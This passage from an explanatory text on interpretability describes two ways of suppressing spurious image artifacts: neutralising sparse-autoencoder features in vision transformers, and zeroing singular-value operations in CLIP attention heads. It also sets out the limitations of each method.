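All these edits need a direction, usually estimated from labelled examples. Alternatively, the network's activations can be split into many components without labels, and a person can pick out the one that represents the artifact.

The residual replacement study does this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each activation vector using a few features from a large learned collection. It computes a value for every feature, keeps the largest few, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the features that remain. To neutralise feature $i$, one replaces its value $f_i$ with its median over the dataset, $\tilde f_i$, which changes the activation vector to

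$$x' = x + (\tilde f_i - f_i)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction.

Unlike the projection edit, this edit doesn't need clean pictures to share one position along $d_i$. A feature that is active in few pictures has a median of zero, so the formula changes nothing in a clean picture where the feature is inactive. The edit therefore behaves as if it had a built-in trigger. It also has a trigger's disadvantages, because it misses the artifact whenever the feature fails to activate, and the step that keeps only the largest values can switch a feature on abruptly.

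Someone also has to recognise the right feature. The researchers manually interpreted 6,600 features from all the layers of three kinds of vision transformer. People found these features easier to interpret than individual activations, but those in the middle layers were often abstract. Some early features were surprisingly specific, such as one that responded to L-shaped corners only if they lined up with the grid of patches. An artifact that moves by a few pixels could therefore activate a different feature, so removing the artifact might require neutralising several features. The researchers report that edits of this kind, chosen by a person, reduced spurious correlations in ImageNet classifiers.

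Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Concepts* that sparse autoencoders trained on similar data can learn completely different sets of features. They avoid this problem by looking only at the network's weights. They studied CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space, where a picture of a dog lies close to the words "a dog".

Each attention step in a transformer consists of several heads that work side by side (these are different from the head of a network in the sense used so far). An attention head has a matrix that determines what it copies from one token to another. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting up a matrix, turns this into a list of separate operations. For a token $x$, the matrix produces

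$$\sum_i \sigma_i\,(r_i\cdot x)\,s_i.$$

Each term measures how far $x$ lies along a reading direction $r_i$, multiplies that amount by a strength $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along a writing direction $s_i$. To interpret a term, Gentile and colleagues compare its direction with CLIP's representations of many words and phrases, and express it as a combination of a few related ones. In a late layer, for example, one direction combined "pink red", "red telephone" and similar phrases.

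Setting $\sigma_i$ to zero stops the attention head from performing that operation. Because the head's writing directions are at right angles to each other, it then writes nothing along $s_i$. This addresses the write-back problem at its source, since the head no longer adds the signal to the residual stream. The method needs no pictures, labels or training. Gentile and colleagues report that it can make CLIP less sensitive to spurious correlations.

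However, it removes only one operation, and other attention heads and the feed-forward steps can still write along the same direction. Finding all the relevant operations could take a long time, as the last four layers of the model they analysed contain 4,096 operations. The method also requires words that describe the artifact. "Watermark" might match a direction well, but the nearly invisible changes to pixel values that Dreyer and colleagues inserted into skin pictures have no obvious name. An operation that writes "red" is also used for every class, so removing it to suppress a red stamp could make strawberries harder to recognise.
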